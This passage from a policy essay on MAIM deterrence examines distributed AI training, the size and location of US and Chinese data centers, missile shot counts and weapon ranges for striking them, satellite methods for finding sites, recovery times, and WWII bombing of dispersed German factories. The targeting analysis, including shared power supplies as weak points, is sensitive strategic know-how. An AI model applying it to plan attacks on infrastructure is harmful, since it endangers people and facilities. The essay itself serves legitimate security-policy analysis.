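The weakest assumption is the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from smaller experiments. DeepSeek-V3's largest batches had 63 million tokens. If the 10-GW run could not use larger batches, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and a 220-millisecond exchange would make training about 80 percent longer. More fiber would shorten the exchange, but signals would still need 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring, adding 9 percent to training time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that, even on a single campus, moving data between chips starts to limit runs beyond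 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP unless batches become much larger.

Synchronizing at every step also means that one silent site holds up the other 22. The operators would have to drop it and resume from a recent saved copy. They would probably lose little work, because every site has the model's weights. After that, the damage would be roughly in proportion to the computing destroyed. If an attack removes a fraction f of it, the rest of the work takes

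1 ÷ (1 − f)

times as long. Losing 12 of 23 equal sites would make the remaining training take about twice as long, and losing 20 would make it take nearly eight times as long. An attacker who wants to stop the project, and not merely slow it, has to hit nearly everything or find something that the sites share, such as the links between them.

Epoch AI does not expect companies to hurry to spread AI development over distant sites. A single campus is simpler to run, has fewer links that can fail and needs permits from fewer authorities. It also leaves developers free to adopt future training methods that need more communication. But electricity supply favors several sites. Utilities are reluctant to promise several gigawatts in one place, and in the United States requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer linked sites,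 each of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts, once a project exceeds about 10 GW.

This complicates one of Hendrycks and Khoja's arguments for MAIM, that a state reveals its intentions by protecting a dangerous project. Digging a cavern for a data center might reveal them, but building near power plants with spare capacity would reveal very little, since a company with no military purpose has the same reasons to do it.

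Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, presents distributed training as one way for the United States to keep racing under attack. Delaney counters, much as Hendrycks and Khoja do, that computing is easy to sabotage today and that protecting it would delay the leader. This objection is strongest for a state that has to build its network from nothing, and weaker for one whose companies already own several large campuses, since the fiber to connect them costs much less than the chips.

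### A thousand small sites

A state might prefer to use far more sites, each small enough to escape notice. Epoch AI considered networks of more than 1,000 sites and thought they would have few advantages, "except perhaps for concealing them". A state that fears attack may want such a network mainly for that concealment.

Divided equally among 1,000 sites, 10 GW comes to 10 MW each, enough for about 51 of the racks in Epoch AI's design. The network ports on those 51 racks could together carry about 1,500 terabits per second. The design calls for two links of 6,000 terabits per second each, so sites this small could not synchronize a model of that size after every step and would have to use DiLoCo or a similar method. On the naive extrapolation, 1,000 sites would then need 3.8 times as much computing as a single campus, so the 10-GW network would train about as fast as a campus of about 2.6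 GW. A few dozen large sites look like a much better choice, unless the state cares more about hiding its sites than about training speed.

### Volunteers on the internet

The largest well-documented training run over the ordinary internet produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join and earn rewards through a blockchain, but each participant needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, far more than a home user would have. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, puts the number of participants at about 20. BlockEden's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) says more than 70, perhaps because it counts everyone who took part at some point.

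Each participant took 30 steps between exchanges and then sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes. Each change took two bits for its value and 12 to say where it belonged. Sending everything at 32 bits would have taken

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

times as much data. A message of 288 gigabytes shrank to about two.

Covenant-72B performed well for its size. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text in a conventional data center, scored 65.6 percent. LLaMA-2 did better on several other tests, and it dates from 2023. Clark thinks Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looks old-fashioned now. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model also trained over the internet, scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about what random guessing would achieve.

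0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, over 1 Gbit/s connections. In March 2026 it announced that it was retraining the model publicly and would release the weights and benchmark results, which would let outsiders check the model's quality. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that Pluralis trained a much smaller model in June 2026 on thousands of chips of different types, some in gaming computers.

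| Run | Parameters | Sites and links | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 (Epoch AI) | Unpublished | Probably 2–4 nearby buildings | Frontier model |
| NVIDIA's test (Aigazine) | 340 billion | 2 data centers, 1,000 km apart | No meaningful loss of performance |
| Google's test (Douillard) | 12 billion | 4 US regions, 2–5 Gbit/s | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronization |
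| Covenant-72B (Lidin and colleagues) | 72 billion | About 20 participants, internet | Comparable to LLaMA-2-70B |
| DiLoCoX-107B (0G Labs) | 107 billion | 1 Gbit/s connections | Company's claim; public retraining announced |
| Pluralis' run (Fair Observer) | 8 billion | Thousands of mixed chips, internet | Trained outside any corporate data center |

Training runs conducted over the internet are still far smaller than frontier runs. Twenty participants with eight chips each have 160 chips, which would fit in three racks. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed internet runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier models. Internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold a year. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect this to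 happen this decade, because it doubts that internet projects can gather enough chips to keep growing that fast.

The shortage of chips limits volunteers much more than it would limit a government. A government that owned a million chips could use the same techniques to run them over poor connections. Covenant-72B adds to the case against MAIM by providing evidence that low-bandwidth connections are enough for a model of useful size. No one has yet tested whether they are enough for a model 1,000 times more demanding.

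### Which work would a recursion need?

Pretraining, which is training a model from scratch on huge amounts of text, is the hardest kind of AI work to disperse. An intelligence recursion would also need several kinds of work that are much easier to disperse.

Reinforcement learning is one part of AI development that can be spread over many sites. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Most of the chips only generate attempts, which they can do without contacting one another and with weights that are a few updates old. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 separate machines to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, this way. Epoch AI reports that generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. For a larger successor, however, Prime Intellect went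 back to a centralized cluster.

The traffic is modest and runs mostly in one direction. In the trillion-parameter example, a distant site would need 160 seconds to receive new weights over a 100 Gbit/s link. It would send back text, with each attempt of 100,000 tokens taking up about 400 kilobytes, so a million attempts would take 32 seconds to return over the same link. The weights still have to be updated at one site or a few closely linked ones, which an attacker would try to find.

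Running AI agents is easier still to disperse. Each copy of a finished model can work in a single rack, and the copies exchange little more than text and computer code. Hendrycks's example of a recursion had 100,000 artificial researchers working at 100 times human speed. Suppose that each produces 1,000 tokens a second, and that the model uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token. The agents would then need

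100,000 × 1,000 × 2 × 50 billion = 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

If a rack delivers a tenth of its theoretical maximum, about 280 racks would be enough. They would draw around 56 MW and could be split among 28 sites of ten racks each. These assumptions are very uncertain. A model that used four trillion parameters for each token, like the one in Epoch AI's 10-GW design, would need 80 times as much power, or about 4.5 GW.

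Small research experiments can also be spread over many sites, since each can run at one site without waiting for the others. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, prepared for its largest model by training a series of smaller ones, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1 percent of the final run's compute. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers sometimes need a big test.

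A recursion would probably spend most of its time running agents, experiments and reinforcement learning, with only occasional large pretraining runs. Epoch AI similarly expects much of the compute in big clusters to go to reinforcement learning and generating training data. If so, most of what MAIM's proponents want to deter could happen at scattered sites, and a rival that waited for one enormous pretraining run might act too late. Attacks could still set back dispersed work, because destroying half the racks would leave the project with half as many artificial researchers and experiments.

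### Smaller sites for the same capability

Better model designs, training data and methods also keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. Estimates of the pace vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated in 2024 that the computing needed for a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Their data ended before the rise of reinforcement learning for reasoning, so the current pace could be quite different.

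The range makes a large difference to how small a site could become. Suppose a capability takes 1 GW of chips today. If the same chips run for the same length of time, the power needed after three years would be

1,000 MW ÷ 2^(36 ÷ h),

where h is the halving time in months. That gives 168 MW for a halving time of 14 months, 44 MW for eight months and 7 MW for five. More efficient chips would lower all three figures. At 168 MW the site would still be a large industrial facility, whereas 7 MW is less than the largest of the modules that Armada makes for military use.

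Marin's current run shows what a small site can already do. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Huxiu reports that it is training on 11 racks for about three months and will use about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At Epoch AI's figure of roughly 200 kW per rack, including cooling, the racks draw about 2.2 MW. The run will use almost six times as much compute as Covenant-72B's and less than a hundredth as much as Grok 4's.

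Frontier AI development is moving away from small sites. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that the power used by the largest runs will grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, reaching 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Developers have mostly used their efficiency gains to build better models rather than smaller data centers. A state that retreated to small sites could keep making models as good as those from one or two years earlier while an undisturbed rival moved further ahead.

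How much this matters depends on what a recursion requires. If a recursion starts once models reach a fixed level of skill, efficiency gains will keep shrinking the site needed to start one, and the threat of attack will become less useful every year. If dominance requires a large lead over everyone else, a state will still need very large amounts of frontier compute, which is harder to disperse. A state might also train its best model on a large, exposed campus and copy the weights to dozens of small sites before anyone attacked. The campus would then be a much less valuable target, although the small sites would do research more slowly.

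Wildeford and Delaney suggested that decentralized training could make AI projects less dependent on particular facilities. A reader defending MAIM commented on their article that states which preferred mutual vulnerability might still agree to centralize their computing. Such an agreement could begin with a few dozen very large sites if it covered only frontier pretraining. To cover agents and small experiments as well, it would have to include sites of a few megawatts, and this size threshold would have to fall as efficiency improved.

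## How large a strike would the present and planned sites require?

Companies are still building very large sites that are visible from above, although a state could spread its frontier compute thinly. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, a public record compiled from satellite images, permits and other open sources, covered 99 AI data centers at the end of November 2026. Their computing equipment could draw 15.7 GW (known as IT power), and cooling and other overheads raised the total to 20.4 GW.

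### The American sites

The five largest sites, all in the United States, have a combined 4.4 GW, or 28 percent of the IT power in the record. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the record covers only 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. If the five sites have the same share of tracked compute as of tracked power, they hold about 13 percent of the world total.

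Colossus 2, in Memphis, is the largest site. It belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists two other users: Anthropic, a competitor, and Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. Anthropic also uses the second-largest site by power, which Amazon owns in New Carlisle, Indiana. An attack on one site can therefore affect several companies, and a company that loses one site may still have another.

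The sites under construction are bigger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach 2.3 GW in 2028. The five largest planned sites would have a combined 9.1 GW, about twice the total for today's top five. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

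### The Chinese sites

China's known sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221-MW campus that should reach 700 MW in 2027. It is in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 km northwest of Beijing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a 170-MW site in the same region. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* covers a 169-MW site that has very little compute for its power, because it apparently uses Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The table measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance.

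| Site | IT power (MW) | Compute (thousands of H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769 |
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | 221 | 123 |
| Huawei Horinger, Hohhot | 170 | 81 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | 169 | 32 |

The three Chinese sites together have about a sixth of Colossus 2's compute. National comparisons also favor the United States, though they are older or cruder. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes about 75 percent of the total performance in its dataset to the United States and 15 percent to China. Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, relaying CNN, cites Stanford research that found the United States had about ten times as many AI data centers as China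 in 2025.

The Chinese figures are much less reliable than the American ones. Epoch AI marks ByteDance's ownership and use of the chips at VNET Bayin as "speculative". Chinese announcements are also hard to reconcile. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that the energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab in August with a planned capacity of 2 GW. ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that a 1-GW campus planned by the AI developer DeepSeek would be much larger than any current Chinese project. Both can be true only if most of Envision's 2 GW has yet to be built.

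Electricity use offers a rough check. Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) reports that the computing industry in Ulanqab used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025. Spread over the year, that comes to

4,300,000,000 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 490,000 kilowatts,

or 490 MW, for all the city's data centers together. The same article puts the computing capacity of the whole of Inner Mongolia at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. Depending on whether that counts 8-bit or 16-bit operations, it equals about 180,000 or 370,000 H100s, which is an eighth or a quarter of Colossus 2.

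But China is building quickly. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm BNEF that the country's active data-center capacity will more than double in five years. Ulanqab had attracted 84 data-center projects by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026).

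Those 84 projects are clustered in one region. The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes Chinas data center landscape* counts more than thirty data centers in a single zone of the city, and in CBS News's *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom*, reporters drove for miles between rows of them. An attacker would have to hit many buildings, but all in the same region, and some may depend on the same substations. China also intends to connect hundreds of data centers across the country into one pool of computing by 2028, according to Mint's *China’s AI power play*. This could matter more for survival, because it would make it easier to move work out of a damaged region.

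### Computing in orbit

A few companies want to put data centers in space. Google announced in November 2025 that it would launch two prototype satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites.

Putting computing in orbit would disperse it but not conceal it, since radar and telescopes can track satellites and their paths are predictable. Heat is again an obstacle, because a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away and must radiate it. A panel at 27 degrees Celsius that radiates from both sides sheds about 830 watts per square meter, so 1 GW would need 1.2 square kilometers of panels. A two-satellite test is far below that scale, and for the next few years an attacker's targets will be on the ground.

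### One project or a whole sector?

Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind a single frontier project in a few huge, hot buildings. Michael Mazarr, a defense analyst who worked with Iskander Rehman on RAND's earlier critique of MAIM, counts far more targets. He writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that neither the United States nor China could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland" without using nuclear weapons.

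Both descriptions fit the records, because one concerns a leading project and the other an entire AI sector. A developer such as Anthropic has much of its known compute at a handful of large sites, but the sector as a whole has far more sites. If 99 sites hold 46 percent of the world's AI compute, and the untracked sites are the same size on average, there are about 215 in all. The untracked sites are probably smaller, so there are probably more of them. Most of the tracked sites are American, so "hundreds" is a reasonable figure for the United States, especially if Mazarr, who does not list his targets, is also counting power plants, laboratories and chip factories.

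The difference comes from how each side expects superintelligence to arrive. MAIM's proponents fear an intelligence recursion inside one project, which a rival could end by disabling that project. Mazarr expects "a thousand incremental steps", with large ecosystems of linked chips producing uneven progress across fields. On that view no single project is decisive, so a rival would have to suppress the whole sector to stop its opponent.

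The number of targets also depends on how the victim responds to the first attack. A government could reassign chips from chatbots and business customers to the project that lost its data center, so an attacker that began with five targets might end up having to attack the sites on Mazarr's list. The proponents' count is therefore the better guide to a strike meant to interrupt a project for a few weeks, while Mazarr's is the better guide to a campaign meant to keep a determined state from continuing.

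To remove 80 percent of the tracked IT power, a rival would have to disable 12.6 GW. If it started with the largest sites, the top five would account for 4.4 GW. The remaining 94 sites average 120 MW, and none has more than 636 MW. The rival would therefore have to disable between 18 and 73 sites.

### How many shots?

A simple model shows how the size of a strike grows with the number of sites. Suppose that each shot has a 70 percent chance of disabling the site it is aimed at, and that the shots succeed or fail independently. If the attacker fires n shots at every one of N sites, the chance of disabling them all is

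(1 − 0.3ⁿ)ᴺ.

An attacker needs 30 shots to disable five sites, because six shots at each give a 99.6 percent chance of disabling all of them, while five at each fall just short of 99 percent. With 50 sites, the attacker needs eight shots at each, or 400 in total. The total rises more than 13-fold for a tenfold increase in sites because there are more chances for one site to survive.

An attacker that can tolerate a few surviving sites needs far fewer shots. With 15 shots against five sites, or 100 against 50, it can be 99 percent confident of disabling at least 80 percent of them. It must accept that up to ten of the 50 sites may still be working.

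Air defenses raise all these numbers. If the defenses stop half the incoming weapons, each shot has only a 35 percent chance of success. The table gives the number of shots needed for at least 99 percent confidence, assuming every site receives the same number.

| Goal | 5 sites | 50 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disable every site | 30 | 400 |
| Disable at least 80 percent of sites | 15 | 100 |
| Disable every site, half of shots intercepted | 75 | 1,000 |
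| Disable at least 80 percent, half intercepted | 40 | 300 |

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer a great deal. One is that a large site has more than one aim point. VNET's campus in Ulanqab will have at least nine buildings, and if each has its own cooling and power, the attacker may have to hit them separately. Five sites with ten such buildings each would require 400 shots, the same number as 50 sites with one aim point each.

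Shared equipment can reduce the size of the strike required, since a single substation or gas pipeline may supply a whole campus or several neighboring ones. Colossus 2 gets power from gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, which an attacker might find easier to disable than the data center itself.

The shots may also not be independent. If the attacker has misjudged how a site is built, or if its guidance system can be jammed, every shot at that site may fail for the same reason, and firing more will not help.

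The model, however, assumes that the attacker fires everything without looking at the results. Data centers cannot move, so an attacker could fire one shot at each, check the damage by satellite and fire again only at the sites that survived. Each site would then take 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, shots on average, and 50 sites would take about 71. This uses far fewer weapons, but it gives the victim time to repair, move its work or retaliate.

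### Which weapons could reach?

The United States is less exposed to conventional attack than China is. China's missiles that can reach the whole United States are built to carry nuclear warheads. Delaney points out in a note that two of them, the DF-41 and DF-5B, do not seem to let China make a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. American commanders who saw dozens of these missiles approaching would have to guess what they were carrying, and Delaney thinks this might make China especially reluctant to use them.

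The Pentagon's reports on Chinese military power put the range of the DF-27, a newer missile, at 5,000 to 8,000 km. At 8,000 km, it could reach Alaska, Hawaii and perhaps a corner of the Pacific Northwest. Memphis, Abilene and New Carlisle are more than 9,000 km from the nearest Chinese territory. Texas, Ohio and Virginia, the states with the most sites in Epoch AI's record, are also out of range.

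China could try to bring weapons closer, either by submarine or by hiding drones near the targets, as Ukraine did before attacking Russian bomber bases in June 2025. Such a raid might disable a few sites, but disabling hundreds would require a very large covert operation inside the United States. The surviving sites would have guards and interceptors before a second attempt.

American conventional weapons can reach Chinese sites more easily. Ulanqab is about 1,000 km from the open Yellow Sea, and the Tomahawk cruise missile can fly roughly 1,600 km. Each of the US Navy's converted Ohio-class submarines carries up to 154 Tomahawks, so three could in principle deliver the 400 shots in the example. The United States fired about 800 Tomahawks during its 2003 invasion of Iraq. But China's air defenses are far stronger than Iraq's were, and the missiles would have to cross some of the most heavily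 defended airspace in the country.

Mazarr's claim is therefore better supported for a Chinese attack on the United States than for an American attack on China. The United States probably has enough conventional missiles to strike hundreds of Chinese targets. Using them would mean a major war, and the ability to hit the targets doesn't show that a government would accept one. The imbalance is awkward for MAIM because the United States has most of the frontier compute, and China, its main rival, can hardly reach it with conventional weapons.

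Delaney notes that a few nuclear detonations high above the atmosphere would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that could damage power grids and electronics over much of the continent and set AI back by years. The number of data centers would hardly matter in such an attack, but it would go far beyond anything the proponents would call limited.

### How can an attacker find the sites?

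A modern AI data center is easy to tell from a warehouse in satellite images. According to *Methodology*, its identifying features are cooling equipment with rows of fans, a line of backup generators, and a substation. Researchers at Epoch AI can find a site knowing little more than its county. After reading that Amazon was building data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the area, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

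Counting the fans also gives a rough estimate of how much power a site uses. At a Google data center in Omaha, the researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. About 80 percent of their power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

Images can also show whether a site is running. At Huawei's Horinger campus, Epoch AI looked for blurred colors where fans were spinning, water vapor above the towers, and cars parked outside. Its researchers sometimes use thermal images from drones. In the United States, public records add a lot of detail, because backup diesel generators usually need an air-quality permit and the applications often include the address, owner and blueprints.

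A Chinese planner could look up the locations of the largest American sites without help from a spy agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that a private firm, SemiAnalysis, already sells similar information to companies.

Chip sales offer another way to estimate how much computing an attacker has not found. If a country has bought a million chips and known sites account for 600,000, the other 400,000 must be somewhere else. Sales figures don't show where, and smuggling makes even the total uncertain. ServerNews reports that the American administration believes DeepSeek used Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a site in Inner Mongolia despite export controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China is using its compute without better information, which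 it could get by, for example, requiring sellers to identify their customers. The article could only express hope that officials had a credible secret estimate.

According to Epoch AI, sites below 100 MW are harder to find but could together provide a significant amount of compute. Standard Amazon data center buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of AI chips. In China, builders often put substations under a roof, and fewer permits are available online. Burying a site and cooling it with river or sea water would make it harder still to find, although the digging itself would be visible.

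Companies often do not disclose who rents a data center or how much of it each tenant uses. An attacker might therefore know the location of every large site in the United States but not which ones were running an intelligence recursion. It would have to find out through espionage or attack many sites that were not involved.

Missing sites do more harm to an attack plan than unreliable weapons, because no number of shots can make up for a target that is not on the list. Suppose that an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each site, independently of the others. Its chance of finding all of them is

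0.95⁵ ≈ 77 percent for 5 sites, and 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8 percent for 50.

With 50 sites, an attacker would almost certainly miss at least one, however many missiles it had. Whether that matters depends on what the missed site can do. A single 10-MW site would add little to frontier training, but it might run a useful number of artificial researchers.

### How quickly could the work resume?

The model is the easiest part of an AI project to save. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on one ordinary hard drive, and a developer that keeps copies in several places will lose only the work done since the last copy. Destroying data centers therefore deprives the project of chips but does not force it to start over.

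Surviving sites could take over some of the work. AI data centers usually draw 60 to 80 percent of the power they are built for, partly because of idle time and maintenance. At 70 percent, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's record would use about 11 GW. If an attack disabled the five largest, the others would have 11.3 GW of capacity, just enough in theory to do all the work. However, operators could not run every chip at full capacity, and software written for Nvidia's chips does not run unchanged on Google's or Amazon's. Still, a government that put one project ahead of its ordinary AI services could probably find the chips it needed within weeks.

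Replacing what an attack destroys takes much longer. In Epoch AI's cost model, a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. If the attacker destroys only power and cooling equipment, most of the investment survives.

Peacetime construction times give some idea of the delay. Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2, next to an existing building, at the end of February 2025. Less than eight months later the site had 239 MW running, and by mid-June 2026 it had 946 MW. Other projects have been slower. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the large sites that Epoch AI tracks.

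Chinese companies might build faster. Yicai Global's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* reports that Alibaba used a modular design to cut construction time to 100 days, from the usual six to 12 months. Epoch AI's images suggest that Huawei's buildings at Horinger took longer, about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation.

China would find chips harder to replace than buildings. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need in large quantities, as the main limit on Huawei's production. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to the Council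 on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But the United States, the most likely attacker, decides whether Nvidia may sell them to China.

Either country could store spare chips, perhaps older ones it had replaced, in several warehouses. Such a reserve is expensive because chips lose value quickly, and the chips would still need a building with power and cooling to run. The reserve would be most useful to a state that expected to lose halls full of servers and had other sites ready for replacements.

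How far would the loss of the largest sites set back the leader? One crude measure is the size of the biggest site that remains. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Stargate Abilene has 69 percent as much compute as Colossus 2, so the loss of Colossus 2 alone would return the record to where it was

7 × log₂(1,475 ÷ 1,019) ≈ 3.7 months

earlier on the trend. Losing all five of the largest would cost at least 6.6 months, since the sixth can be no bigger than the fifth. Delaney counts maiming attacks as successful if they delay American AI by at least six months, and by this measure a strike on five sites would just pass. The measure ignores work that could continue across several smaller sites, which would shorten the delay. It also ignores the effect of war on construction and on the supply of chips from Taiwan, which would lengthen it.

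To hold a rival down for longer, the attacker would have to keep striking. Suppose it again has a 70 percent chance with each shot, checks the results, and hits each of N sites as soon as it reopens. If rebuilding takes r months, the attacker needs

N ÷ (0.7 × r)

shots a month. For 50 sites that take a year to rebuild, this is about six a month. If the attacker has damaged only cooling and power, and repairs take one month, it is about 71. Attacks that spare the chips are easier to present as limited, but the attacker has to repeat them much more often.

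## What happened when buried or dispersed programs were attacked?

No state is known to have bombed a frontier training project, so evidence on how one would recover has to come from attacks on other targets. The largest case is the Allied bombing of German aircraft factories in the Second World War. Attacks on Iraqi and Iranian nuclear sites are closer in purpose to a maiming attack, because the attackers wanted to stop one dangerous project. In March 2026, Iranian drones also hit commercial data centers.

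### German aircraft factories, 1943–45

After the war, an American government team called the US Strategic Bombing Survey inspected German plants, questioned officials and read captured production records. It published a summary, *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1945), and a detailed *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947).

German planners had prepared for air attack before the war by putting new aircraft plants in open country and usually dividing each among several buildings spread over 30 or 40 acres. The industry also had much more capacity than it used. Most plants worked a single shift until 1944, so in theory the Allies could have destroyed half of them without reducing output.

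In 1943 the Allies dropped 5,092 tons of bombs on 14 plants. Monthly deliveries of the Me 109, the standard German fighter, fell from 725 in July to 357 in December, though bad weather caused part of the drop. The heaviest raids came in the last week of February 1944. On the first day more than 1,000 heavy bombers struck 12 plants, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Industry Crippled*.

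That same month Germany ordered the whole industry to disperse. Saur, the official in charge, planned to split 27 main plants into 729 small ones and had reached about 300 when the war ended. Engine makers spread from 51 locations to 249 between April and August.

German aircraft production rose despite the bombing. The air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, and deliveries were higher in March 1944 than in January. Dispersal explains only part of the increase. Managers had planned it six to nine months earlier, and *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2010) traces the growth in output to investment that began before the war. The bombs also damaged buildings more than their contents. Saur estimated that raids had damaged three-quarters of the airframe factories by March 1944. At the worst hit, 75 percent of the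 buildings were damaged but only 30 percent of the machines and tools.

Still, Germany paid a substantial price. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimates that it lost 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, a period in which it built 53,000. As a share of what it could have built, the loss was

18,000 ÷ (53,000 + 18,000) ≈ 25 percent.

Bomb damage and dispersal each reduced German aircraft output by roughly an eighth of its potential. These figures are not very firm because they compare actual production with an estimate of what the plants could have made. The investigators thought that Germany would have lost at least as much aircraft production if it had left its factories where they were.

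One industry leader estimated that dispersed production needed 20 percent more workers to move, inspect and track parts. The many small shops had too few supervisors and toolmakers, and design changes became very hard to make everywhere at once.

The worst weakness of Germany's dispersed aircraft industry was its dependence on transport. Plants sometimes made parts of the same aircraft several hundred miles apart. After bombing wrecked the railways in late 1944, assembly plants could not get engines and parts, and production collapsed. A dispersed AI project would depend on fiber and power lines in much the same way, although operators can reroute data more easily than freight.

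Some of the industry moved underground. Daimler-Benz put engine work in a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, where damp air harmed the machine tools, cold drafts made workers ill, and falling rock killed some of them. Bombs that hit local power stations also stopped work in the mine. Its managers concluded that an underground plant was "a hopeless undertaking" without its own power, water and transport. Moving engine production into the tunnels at Nordhausen set Junkers back three months. Concentration-camp prisoners did much of the digging there, and thousands of them died.

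The aircraft maker Messerschmitt compared one of its underground plants with a factory it had hidden in a forest.

| | Forest factory, Gauting | Underground plant, Kematen |
|---|---|---|
| Working floor area | 60,000 square feet | 27,000 of a planned 45,000 square feet |
| Construction time | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
| Cost | 700,000 reichsmarks | 4,076,000 reichsmarks |
| Working time lost to raids | 50 hours a month | None |

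The underground plant cost about 13 times as much per square foot of finished working space and took at least five times as long to build. Given this, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's estimate that burying a data center takes three to five times as long as building on the surface seems reasonable, at least for rushed construction.

The forest factories were cheap wooden sheds with green roofs, and the Allies never learned exactly where any of them were. A modern attacker would have a better chance of finding its targets, since satellites can detect the heat from a data center. But the Allies also misjudged German output. They predicted that Germany would build 22,440 aircraft in 1944, little more than half the true number, and their information got worse as the factories scattered.

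Harrison and Voth (2025) conclude in *War of attrition* that modern industrial economies were "a tough target" for both sides, though governments made civilians bear the burden of adapting. The aircraft Germany built did not save its air force. By the spring of 1944, American escort fighters had killed many of its experienced pilots, and German generals said they had only 80 working planes to oppose the Normandy landings. Fuel then ran short. A dispersed AI project could likewise survive an attack but accomplish little if the same campaign cut off its electricity or its supply of new chips.

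### Why the oil plants did worse

The fuel ran short because Germany could not easily disperse its synthetic oil plants, each of which was a vast complex of connected equipment. The plants were making 316,000 tons a month when the attacks began in May 1944, but only 17,000 by September.

The largest German synthetic oil plant, Leuna, had a smoke screen and the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe. After the first raid, several thousand workers got it partly running again in about ten days. They repaired it again when the bombers returned. Over a year the Allies attacked Leuna 22 times, flew 6,552 bomber sorties and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs, more than twice what they had dropped on aircraft plants in 1943 and the last week of February 1944 combined. The plant's output averaged 9 percent of capacity.

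An industry can recover if the attacker stops, as German ball-bearing production did after the raids on Schweinfurt. In October 1943 the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a single raid there, and they did not return for four months. Germany used the time to disperse the industry, and by the autumn of 1944 production had returned to its earlier level.

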